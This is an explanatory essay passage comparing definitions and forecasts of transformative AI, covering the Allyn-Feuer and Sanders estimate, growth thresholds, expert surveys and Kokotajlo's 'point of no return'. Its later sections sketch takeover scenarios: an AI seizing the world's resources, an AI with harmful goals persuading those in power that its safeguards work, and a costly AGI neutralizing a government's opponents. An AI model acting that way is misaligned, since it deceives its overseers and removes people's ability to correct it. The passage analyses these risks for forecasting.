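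The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a large share of the work while progress kept its earlier pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is stronger evidence about speed because it relied on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was describing causes in an interview. But the report is a month older than the interview, and the situation may have changed.

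Ajeya Cotra and Ramez Naam draw very different conclusions from figures like these. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with what agents do inside companies. For the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, he finds that projections based on benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. His comparison is a good reason not to equate benchmark scores with research ability, but it doesn't rule out a doubling in speed, since agents can save a lot of time on short tasks.

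This evidence concerns AI research, where many experiments are programs that run in hours or days. It is stronger evidence that expensive AI would become cheap fairly soon than that discoveries in medicine or energy would come rapidly. If prices halved every three and a half months instead of every seven, an AI that cost $10,000 an hour in early 2032 would fall to $25 an hour in mid-2034 instead of about 2037.

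## An estimate of under one percent by 2043

Whether scarce AI counts as transformative can change a forecast's probability as well as its date. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest asked about AI that could do nearly every valuable task at roughly human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance of such AI by 2043 at 0.4%. The contest judges' initial estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

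Both authors took AI seriously. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They called AI that met the contest's definition "transformative AGI." They estimated a 0.4% chance of it by 2043, and the same method gave 41% by 2100. Their term is far stricter than Karnofsky's "transformative AI," because the AI has to be cheap and, as they read the contest, already in use on a huge scale.

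### Ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions that they thought the world must meet by 2043. They estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the world had met the ones above it in the list. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the world meets all ten:

| Condition | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
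| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 in computation | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
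| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

No single estimate is extreme, but the probabilities multiply to about 1% for the five conditions about what people have to invent and build, and to about 38% for the five about avoiding derailment.

Readers could substitute their own probabilities, including 100% for any condition they thought unnecessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that readers would find it hard to get a result above 10%. Doubling the probability of every technical condition (capped at 100%) and ignoring deliberate slowdowns by people or AI raises the result only to 14%.

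"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" acknowledges that a product of ten uncertain numbers is almost bound to be small, and offers its 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the framework can also produce a large probability. The 2100 estimate drops the condition about faster learning, since AI would have decades to learn at a human pace. It also raises the probability of the cost condition from 16% to 75%, and that of the condition about chips and power from 46% to 99%. The higher estimate shows that the framework doesn't give a low probability for every date, but it doesn't show that all ten conditions are necessary.

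### Why they required AI at scale

The contest's definition mentions a price but no quantity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders inferred the quantity from the contest's purpose, which was to learn about threats to humanity's existence. They thought such threats usually came either from a superintelligent AI doing something extraordinary once, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, or from AI taking over so much of the world's ordinary work that it endangers human civilization.

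An AI has to design a lethal virus only once, so the harm it could do doesn't depend on its hourly price or its ability to do other jobs. But the contest's definition specified ordinary tasks done at human prices, so the paper concluded that the contest must be concerned with work done in bulk, which requires a great deal of AI.

This reading of the definition is reasonable, but it probably doesn't fit the contest, since the virus example shows that even a very expensive AI could threaten humanity's existence. The same point applies to the discovery route, because a useful invention, like a catastrophe, only has to happen once.

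Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention two kinds of machine that could exist by 2043 but would not count under their reading. The first is AGIs as intelligent as people that advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers but need enormous amounts of computing power. The second is robots that can do most human labor but cost too much to replace most low-wage workers.

They defined "human cost" as $25 an hour, which had to cover computation, a share of the cost of training and, where necessary, a robot body. They meant the figure to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less. To measure scale, they imagined AI doing a tenth of the world's commercial work, or about a trillion hours a year.

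### Where the lowest estimates come from

The 16% for cost lowers the forecast the most, and it starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. The common guess is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is counted as one operation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was far too low. They multiplied it by 1,000 because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single biological neuron. They multiplied it by another 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second and, they reasoned, computes at each opportunity to fire, whether or not it does. The result is 10²⁰ operations a second, or 10²¹ if the starting figure is a more cautious 10¹⁶.

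They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would then take between 100,000 and a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, which they summarized as about $1 million. To reach $25 an hour, that cost would have to fall 40,000-fold.

Better chips would probably lower the price by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2043, so most of the reduction had to come from AI needing much less computation than a brain. Nobody knew how much computation AI would need, so they gave a 10% probability to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer up to 10²⁵ or more. They combined these probabilities with their forecast for chips and found a 16% chance of a price below $25. Nearly all of that chance came from cases where AI needed at most a thousandth of their lower estimate of the brain's computation.

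The 16% is sensitive to small choices. It excludes several combinations of chips and computation that cost exactly $25 an hour, and including them would raise it to about 25%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven equally likely levels of need for chips and power. At the three lowest, which run up to a million silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) and ten large power plants, they put the chance of building enough between 86% and 98%. At ten million wafers and 100 plants it fell to 34%, and beyond that it was close to zero. The average over all seven levels is 46%. Both this estimate and the cost estimate depend heavily on how much computation AI will need, which is unknown.

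### Removing conditions

One reader of the essay replied that an AI able to threaten humanity's existence should count as transformative regardless of its cost. The reader thought this fit both the contest's purpose and the usual definition of the term. An expensive superhuman AI might then qualify without cheap computation or cheap robots, and perhaps without a vast expansion of chip factories and power plants.

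To remove a condition, divide the product by its probability:

| Conditions removed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% |
| Cost and robots | 0.4% / (0.16 × 0.60) | About 4% |
| Cost, robots, chips and power | The same, divided by 0.46 | About 9% |
| Cost, robots, chips and power, faster learning | The same, divided by 0.40 | About 23% |

Removing the conditions on cost, robots, and chips and power raises the forecast from 0.4% to 9%, which is almost 23 times as high and close to the bottom of the judges' range. A forecaster with exactly the same beliefs as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about computers, robots and war could give either answer, depending on which conditions the definition includes.

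Removing the requirement for faster learning is harder to justify as a change of definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included it because people need 20 to 30 years of practice to master complex work, and each lesson builds on the ones before. An AI that learned the same way couldn't be ready by 2043 even if somebody had built it in 2023. A single expensive AI scientist would have this problem too, since it would still have to learn science. A looser definition helps only because the AI needs fewer skills and can do without those that take years of physical practice. The 23% estimate therefore best suits someone who also thinks AI will learn quickly.

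### Why the results are approximate

Dividing by a probability removes one condition but leaves the others as they were, although each depended on the conditions above it. Several would change in a world where AGI was scarce:

- **Algorithms.** The 60% is for algorithms that can learn nearly any human task. Algorithms that only had to do excellent research might be easier to invent.
- **Regulation.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to act partly because cheap AI would frighten people about their jobs. A hundred very expensive machines would put few people out of work.
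- **War.** They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. This makes a 30% chance of derailment. Much of the danger came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A few machines would need fewer chips, but rival countries might be even more afraid of a superhuman AI that only one government could use.
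- **Timing.** They expected transformative AGI to arrive only in the last few years before 2043, if it arrived in time at all, so even a short delay could be decisive. Expensive AGI could arrive sooner, which would leave less time for a disaster beforehand and more time to recover from one.

Most of these changes would raise the forecast, though the effect on the risk of war could go either way. But the 9% and the 23% are only rough chances that a very capable AI exists, and including the chance that it has a large enough effect would lower the forecast. If scarce AGI had a 50% chance of making discoveries that transformed the economy, the 23% would fall to about 11%. A forecaster concerned with the threat to humanity would instead have to include the chance that the AI was dangerous.

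In the online discussion of the essay, Sanders agreed that with a more liberal definition "we would have forecasted higher probabilities". His examples of such definitions were AGI as smart as people and AI that more than doubled the world's economic output. He didn't say how much higher the probabilities would have been.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano raised a different problem that applies even under the strict definition. He argued that many of the ten conditions would make transformative AI easier to achieve but aren't necessary for it. Very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips, for example, and a very capable AI could get useful work out of mediocre robots.

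He compared the estimate to a mistake about adding random numbers. Take five independent numbers, each as likely to be above its average as below it. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. But the chance that their sum is above average is much higher, 50% if the numbers follow a bell curve, because a high number can make up for a low one. Someone who needed only a high sum but assumed that all five numbers had to be high would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of 16.

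Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, so they already accounted for progress in one area helping another. The 46% for chips and power, for instance, was much higher than it would have been without the assumption that the world was on its way to AGI. He also pointed out that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI past 2043, so it included cases where wars happened but did little damage to AI.

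This is a good answer to the objection that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders simply multiplied unrelated numbers or treated every war as fatal, but it doesn't solve the problem with the five random numbers. Those numbers are independent, so each has a 50% chance of being above average whatever the others are, and the chance that all five are above average is still 3%. The multiplication is correct, but success doesn't require all five to be above average. Christiano made much the same objection in his response. It is weaker for the cost condition than for algorithms, learning speed and robots, because the estimate does allow for efficient AI making up for expensive chips.

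The list is also one-sided, since it has five ways for events to delay AI and none for events to speed it up. Another reader suggested adding three:

- an international race to build AGI
- a surge of investment
- scientific breakthroughs by an AGI that was itself too expensive to qualify

If each has a 5% chance of putting the world on course, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, and the overall forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%.

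Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events and agreed that they would lead to much higher numbers. But 5% may be too high. Before 2043, a surge of investment would have to make up for everything else the world lacked, possibly including the algorithms. The breakthroughs are more plausible, because an expensive AGI could look for cheaper ways to run AI.

Christiano's objection and the three additions concern the method, so they can explain a large gap between two forecasts that use the same definition. Someone who compares the 0.4% with a higher forecast has to check for differences in both definition and method.

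### The estimate and the AI of 2026

A few months after the release of GPT-4, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "something fundamental" was missing from AI algorithms, and that models like GPT-4 had little ability to plan, reflect or search. They pointed to the slow progress of self-driving cars, and to a project that had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and still couldn't make it crawl.

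The algorithms are much better known now. OpenAI's agents needed planning and search to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Self-driving cars have also become weaker evidence for pessimism, since Alphabet's Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2025. But OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of their longer research tasks, so it is uncertain whether the same methods can become reliable at nearly everything, as the definition requires.

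Learning speed is less of a worry for work on a computer. AI systems have reached the frontier of mathematical research without 20 or 30 years of practice. In 2023 Christiano argued that thousands of copies of an AI could practice at once and pool what they learned. Sanders accepted much of this but thought that some skills would depend on slow, expensive feedback from the real world. He found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practicing on huge numbers of children. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about how quickly it could learn such skills.

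The biggest change concerns cost. The estimate based on language models, 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for an hour of human-equivalent work, is roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate for the brain. They gave a 10% probability to their lowest range for the computation needed, 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer. If the true figure is in that range, their forecast for chips implies about a 98% chance of meeting the cost condition instead of 16%.

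Actual bills also suggest that the paper overestimated the cost of AI, at least for the work it can already do. The rough figure of $53 an hour for OpenAI's agents in October 2026 is probably too low, but the true list price would have to be almost 20,000 times that to reach $1 million an hour.

AI may still not meet the cost condition, since the tasks it can't yet do may need far more computation. But the main reason for doubt is now the cost of failures and supervision rather than the price of computation.

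There is also some new evidence about chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described the growth of Nvidia's data-center revenue, about 50% a year, as "blistering". That revenue then rose from about $15 billion in the company's 2023 fiscal year to about $115 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly tripling each year. Part of the increase came from higher prices, and revenue doesn't directly measure the supply of wafers or power plants. Still, the increase makes rapid expansion look more likely than it did in 2023. AI that needs less computation would also need fewer chips.

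The other six conditions are nearly as uncertain. AI's progress at computer-based work doesn't show whether factories can build tens of millions of capable robots a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought might be needed to do a tenth of the world's work. Regulation, war, pandemics, economic depression and delays caused by AI itself have not derailed AI so far, but most of the forecast period is still to come.

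Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 raises algorithms to 90%, faster learning to 80%, cost to 70%, and chips and power to 75%, and leaves the other six numbers alone. These are only examples, but they show how new evidence affects each definition:

| | With the 2023 numbers | With the example numbers for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten conditions | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| Without cost, robots, chips and power | 9% | 27% |

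With the new numbers, the strict forecast becomes about 21 times as high, while the looser one triples. The two forecasts now differ by a factor of about three, down from almost 23 in 2023. The more confident a forecaster is that capable AI will be cheap and plentiful, the less it matters whether the definition requires this.

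## Transformation measured by economic growth

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether people could build AI of a certain ability, at a certain price and in a certain quantity. A forecaster can avoid most of these conditions by looking only at economic growth. If AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did, world output should start to grow much faster, whether the cause is cheap AI labor or discoveries made by a few expensive machines.

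### From the industrial revolution to growth of 20–30%

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra compared transformative AI to the industrial revolution. The user nostramus quotes her reasoning in a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so the industrial revolution made growth about ten times faster. Cotra thought of transformative AI as software that would make it ten times faster again. The world economy was growing by 2% to 3% a year, so the software would have to raise growth to between 20% and 30% a year, which would more than double the economy in four years.

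Cotra assumed that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable, so her definition of transformative AI concerns potential effects rather than actual ones. Tom Davidson's Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, gives her estimates of the probability of transformative AI as roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

The analogy matches how much the industrial revolution accelerated growth, but a transformation could instead match the revolution's total effect on living standards. Output per person took about two centuries to rise 30-fold after 1800. The same rise would take 13 years at 30% annual growth and 70 years at 5%. Someone born into an economy growing at 5% could therefore see as large a change in living standards as industrialization brought, even if growth stayed far below Cotra's threshold.

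### Thresholds of 15% and 30%

If output grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Small differences between rates become enormous over time:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after 20 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.6 times | Roughly the present growth of the world economy |
| 15% | 5 years | 16 times | A 2022 forecasting tournament |
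| 20% | 3.8 years | 38 times | The bottom of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 times | Several Metaculus questions |

How much the threshold affects a forecast depends on how growth speeds up. If annual growth is 2.5% in 2030 and doubles every five years, it passes 15% around 2043 and 30% around 2048. If it instead rises by one percentage point a year, it still passes 15% around 2043 but doesn't reach 30% until around 2058. If it levels off at 20%, the transformation has happened under a 15% threshold but not under a 30% one.

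The wording also has to rule out recoveries. If a war cut world output from 100 to 75 and peace restored it to 100 within a year, the economy would have grown by 33% without anything new happening. One Metaculus question avoids this problem by having forecasters predict when output will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year.

### Counting catastrophe as transformation

An AI that killed most of humanity would be unlikely to raise GWP, at least as people measure it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, therefore dates transformative AI to the first year after 2022 in which at least one of three things happens:

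- GWP exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- The world's consumption of primary energy exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- Fewer than a billion biological humans remain alive on Earth.

Barnett put growth first because he expected AI's most important effect to be automating labor. He added energy in case AI rapidly transformed the world but GDP statistics badly mismeasured the change. The population condition covers what he called a hard takeoff, in which a single AI quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thought this less than 20% likely, but found it hard to argue that an AI that did so much harm wasn't transformative.

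The energy condition might also cover a takeover that left many people alive. A response to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting group's predictions, points out that GDP could collapse if an AI overpowered humanity and seized the world's resources for its own goal. The AI would still need energy. The difference between someone's forecasts for energy use and growth might therefore show how likely they think a takeover is.

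None of the three conditions mentions AI, so a nuclear war that left 900 million survivors or a sudden boom in fusion power would technically bring about Barnett's "year of TAI". This flaw is small if AI is by far the most likely cause, but the forecast inevitably includes some probability of other disasters.

Barnett estimated a 47% chance of meeting his definition before 2043, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4% for theirs. His definition has no cost condition, but it is stricter in requiring AI to have had its effect, not merely to exist. Much of the gap probably comes from different beliefs about AI. For example, Barnett estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the lower of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's two estimates was 100,000 times higher. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing substantial delayed it, but his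 median was closer to 20 years once he allowed for regulation, war and errors in his own model.

Research on interest rates gives a different reason for including catastrophe. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) asked whether financial markets expected either of two kinds of AI. Aligned transformative AI makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI causes human extinction.

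People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) shows the similarity:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of death, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Raising growth to 30% raises the rate to 31%. With growth still at 2%, adding a 28% yearly chance of extinction also raises the rate to 31%.

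Real interest rates can therefore be a sign of either expected growth or expected extinction, but they don't show which. A definition based only on growth would leave out the extinction risk that rates might also reflect. Stock prices are harder to interpret, as Chow and colleagues point out, because expected growth might raise them while expected extinction would lower them. The formula also leaves out uncertainty, which could lead nervous people to save more and so push interest rates down.

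### The Metaculus forecasts

Barnett also helped to write a question for Metaculus. Aldred and Barnett (2023), in *When will we have transformative AI?*, ask for a date, and the website combines the answers into a single estimate. The title doesn't tie that date to any growth rate. The 130% question is purely about growth, and its estimate is much later:

| Date of the estimate | Transformative AI | World GDP exceeds 130% of its previous peak |
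|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | June 2037 | October 2050 |
| Early November 2025 | September 2043 | January 2055 |
| Later in November 2025 | February 2044 | December 2055 |
| February 26, 2026 | May 2040 | October 2059 |

Between November and February, the estimate for transformative AI moved almost four years earlier, while the estimate for growth moved almost four years later. The February figures come from the Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the page. They predate the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026, so the estimates may have changed since.

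Readers shouldn't put too much weight on movements this large. By February, only 169 people had answered the question about transformative AI, and 114 the one about growth. The uncertainty in the forecasts is also far greater than the movements. In July 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) ran from August 2029 to May 2059, with 11% of the probability after 2100.

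Two other forecasting questions directly link AI's abilities to growth. In February 2026, forecasters expected world GDP to rise 25% above its previous peak about four years after the arrival of AGI, though their range ran from about a year before AGI to 16 years after it. In January 2025, forecasters who answered Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* put the chance of a year with 30% growth within 15 years of such AI at 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that human-level AI would not be followed by such growth in that time. A forecaster who accepted the 60% and gave human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 would put the chance that it arrives by then and is followed by such growth within 15 years at only 42%.

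### Very capable AI and growth of 4%

Chow and colleagues considered defining aligned transformative AI as technology that can do every cognitive task people do, rather than by its effect on growth. They thought the choice of definition was unimportant for their purposes because such technology would plausibly accelerate growth anyway. Most economists seem to doubt that it would.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy as they expected it to turn out, and then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030:

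- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person can.
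- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The rapid scenario is therefore close to the definitions of AGI that have a cost condition. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47%, and the slow one 39%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

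The median forecasts for yearly US growth, averaged over five years, were:

| Group | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

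Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast for the rapid scenario as growth of around 4%. At that rate the economy doubles in 18 years instead of 28. AI could therefore pass a demanding test of ability while growth stays far below every threshold. The thresholds are for the world and the forecasts are for the United States, but this difference hardly changes the conclusion. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 4%, all other countries together would have to grow by almost 19% for the world to reach 15%, and by almost 39% for it to reach 30%.

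Respondents were very uncertain about growth even within the rapid scenario. Economists' typical 80% range for 2045–2049 was 1% to 7%, and AI experts' was 2.3% to 9.3%. Some experts expected growth well above 10%. Experts disagreed about the distant future mostly because they held different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Two people can therefore give the same date for AGI and very different dates for a growth threshold.

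AI could change society even if growth stayed low. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for around half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of US wealth. Someone who measured transformation by employment or equality might say that the forecast of transformative AI had come true in this scenario, though the economy in 2050 would be only about a quarter larger than if it had grown by 2.5% a year. An economy growing by 30% a year grows by a quarter in about ten months.

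### Why they expected so little growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they were widely adopted. Power plants, data centers and factories take years to build, and some sectors will still depend on human labor. Aging populations, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could offset part of the gain. Some economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

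AI might cause a war or a collapse of society, which would reduce output. Output might also fall if AI led most people to stop working. The respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these problems. A few thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure, because nobody knows whether it would include an economy in space or whether the United States would still exist.

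The argument from precedent is weaker than it looks, because no economy in 1700 had sustained the growth that later became normal. An economist then could have used the same argument to rule out the industrial revolution. The argument from slow adoption is stronger, since even the software behind the rapid scenario would need many robots and chips. But slow adoption explains a delay better than it explains growth of 3.5% two decades later.

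The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so the AI in question might barely exist during those five years. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are better evidence because forecasters had to imagine the effects of AI that had been superhuman for 15 years or more and had presumably kept improving.

Even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, and respondents who expected less still had to choose it. This could make ambitious forecasts seem cautious. Each scenario also combines research, writing, programming and robotics, so a respondent who expected AI to excel at mathematics but robots to remain clumsy had to decide which scenario fitted best overall. By autumn 2026, AI had gone well beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, but that is little evidence of progress in household robots.

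Because the scenarios require AI's abilities to cost no more than human labor, they also leave out transformation through discoveries made by more expensive AI. If a handful of machines costing $10,000 an hour revolutionized energy, their research wouldn't count toward the rapid scenario. Economists agreed that AI's contribution to research had the most potential to raise growth, so it might have been interesting to ask them about AI that is brilliant but scarce.

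One reader of the institute's summary objected that economists think of AI as something that speeds up existing work, whereas fleets of robots could let companies abandon warehouses, shift schedules and layers of management that exist only because people work there. Earlier technologies did eventually bring benefits this way. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity once their owners had redesigned them around it. But the economists' point is that this redesign took decades.

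### The point of no return

One objection to growth as a measure doesn't depend on how much growth AI will produce. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people concerned about the dangers of AI should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This would probably be a period rather than a single day, and it could come well before any visible disaster.

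Growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI. But they might require different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after a different delay. Kokotajlo therefore thought that anyone who expected the two to coincide had to explain why. He listed several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- **Politics or war.** A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be clever enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. To speed up the world economy, AI might first have to become cheaper than human workers in a great many jobs.
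- **Weak opposition.** An AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade those in power that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.
- **Hoarding.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research secret, so that the economy never got the benefit.
- **Persuasion.** AI propaganda might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage AI.
- **Destruction.** Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo thought dozens of groups could already do the first and none could do the second.

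In one of his scenarios, a government takes over a country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting human behavior, and it soon neutralizes its opponents. This has little effect on the economy, because the AGI is too expensive to do ordinary work. The danger is that a scarce AI may need to win only one argument to gain control, whereas its discoveries can enrich the world only after other people copy them.

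Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in gross world product did not pick up much until around 1850. He thought that by 1700 it was too late for anyone else to prevent European dominance.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version, replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better guide than gross world product, and said the industrial revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

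The world figures he posted in that discussion could also lower the threshold in Cotra's analogy. By those figures, output grew by about 0.1% a year from 1000 to 1500 but by 0.27% from 1500 to 1700. If the later rate is the right starting point, the industrial revolution made growth less than four times faster, and the same multiplication gives a threshold of about 8% to 11% instead of 20% to 30%.

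Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should speed up somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth might require AI to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he stood by the argument and still thought the point of no return would probably come first. He reported that Paul Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because companies might develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

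Neither Kokotajlo nor Christiano can settle this from history, since nobody has passed a point of no return with AI. Kokotajlo's list does at least show that a forecast of growth can't serve as a forecast of danger without an argument connecting the two. A government that waited for 15% growth before regulating AI would be relying on Christiano's view.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for goods, so it misses much of the benefit of cheap ones. If a medicine costs $20 to make, is worth $100 to each patient, and is sold at cost to 100 million people, GDP includes the $2 billion of sales but not the other $8 billion of benefit. If the medicine replaces a treatment that cost $1,000, spending on the disease falls by $98 billion. Patients can spend the savings on other things, but their better health adds to GDP only if it lets them work more.

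Growth is an especially poor measure of transformation through discoveries, because the cheaper a discovery is to copy, the less of its value appears in sales. GDP also leaves out longer lives, unpaid work, leisure, political freedom and most damage to the environment.

Rapid change creates a further difficulty, because statisticians have to choose which prices to use when they add different goods together. Imagine an economy that produces 10 units of computing and 90 haircuts, each priced at $1. Within a year AI makes computing 100 times as plentiful, and its price falls to one cent:

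| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $100 | $1,090 | 990% |
| New | $90.10 | $100 | 11% |

Growth far exceeds a 30% threshold when measured at the old prices but falls below it at the new ones. The US government uses a kind of average of the two methods, which in this case gives growth of about 250%. In an ordinary year the methods nearly agree. They diverge most when some goods become much cheaper and much more plentiful than others, which many people expect AI to cause.

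One defense of defining transformation by growth is that growth can be measured. Governments publish GDP every year, so two forecasters can use the figures to settle a bet, whereas nobody will ever score the forecasts on Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Small errors in GDP don't matter much when the threshold is 30% growth, since no plausible revision would turn 3% into 30%. Kokotajlo replied to this defense that a vague definition of what matters is better than a precise definition of something else. He thought the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than GWP, though it has the weakness that Chow and colleagues found in stock prices generally.

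The flaws in this measure matter more when growth is slow. If world output grew by 30% a year for several years, it would be hard to deny that something on the scale of the industrial revolution was happening. Growth of 3% would be much weaker evidence that nothing had happened, because AI might have cured most diseases at little cost, or a government might have quietly lost control of the technology.

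## Which moment a forecast dates

Economic growth can show that AI has changed the world, but only some time after the AI responsible starts operating. A forecaster who dates when that AI starts operating will therefore give an earlier year than one who dates when the growth appears, even if they agree about everything else.

In their 2026 report for RAND, an American policy research organization, Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that a forecast could refer to:

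- **Capability existence.** An AI system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment.** People use the ability in popular products or in their ordinary work, but society hasn't changed much yet.
- **Onset of societal transformation.** AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a significant scale.

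AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

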